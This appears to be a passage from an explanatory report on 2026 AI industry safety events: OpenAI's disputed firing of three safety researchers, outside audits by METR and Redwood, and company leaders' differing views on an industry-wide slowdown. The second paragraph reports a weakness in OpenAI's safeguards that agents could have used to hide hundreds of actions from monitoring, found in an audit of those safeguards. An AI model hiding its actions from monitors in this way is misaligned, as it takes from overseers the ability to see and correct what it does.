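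OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers on 1 October, the day training resumed. All three had earlier raised concerns about such designs. In a *Wall Street Journal* report republished as Hindustan Times' *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*, OpenAI says that they broke rules on sensitive information and that it did not fire them for raising safety concerns. The researchers dispute this. According to Forlini (2026), in *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*, all three had been involved in investigating the Hugging Face break-in. Because the facts are disputed, the dismissals are weak evidence that safety had lost priority. OpenAI's research leaders say they agree that keeping models' reasoning open to monitoring requires a commitment from the whole industry, including OpenAI.

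Outside researchers have gained somewhat more access to developers' systems. In October Anthropic agreed to give METR's staff "employee-like access" to its systems, though not to the designs of its models. OpenAI ran a trial in which researchers from METR and Redwood assessed its safeguards. On 22 October the researchers reported several new weaknesses, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. OpenAI said it had fixed those affecting its production safeguards, but METR and Redwood had not checked the fixes. METR also said that OpenAI had redacted some of the findings.

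### Leaders who saw no need for a general slowdown

Some leaders did not conclude from the same incidents that they should slow down. On 14 August, four days before OpenAI announced its pause, Anthropic said that its most capable models would not require one if it followed the safeguards in its latest risk report. Axios noted that this reversed the companies' usual roles, since Anthropic had traditionally been the more cautious in public.

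Anthropic had probably already paused its riskier training environments when it made its statement, so the contrast is smaller than it appears. The company objected to a general pause, not to stopping work that looked unsafe. On 31 August it added that the world would benefit if the industry adopted a verifiable way to coordinate its pace as soon as possible. This fits its earlier argument that if one company pauses alone, less careful rivals may set the pace.

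In September, Mark Zuckerberg went further, implying that an industry-wide slowdown was unnecessary even though Meta had delayed one of its own models over safety and security, according to ETV Bharat's *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns* (2026). Someone can consistently hold both positions if they trust each company to recognise when its own model is unsafe, but OpenAI's missed warnings in May and June are a reason to doubt that companies will always do so.
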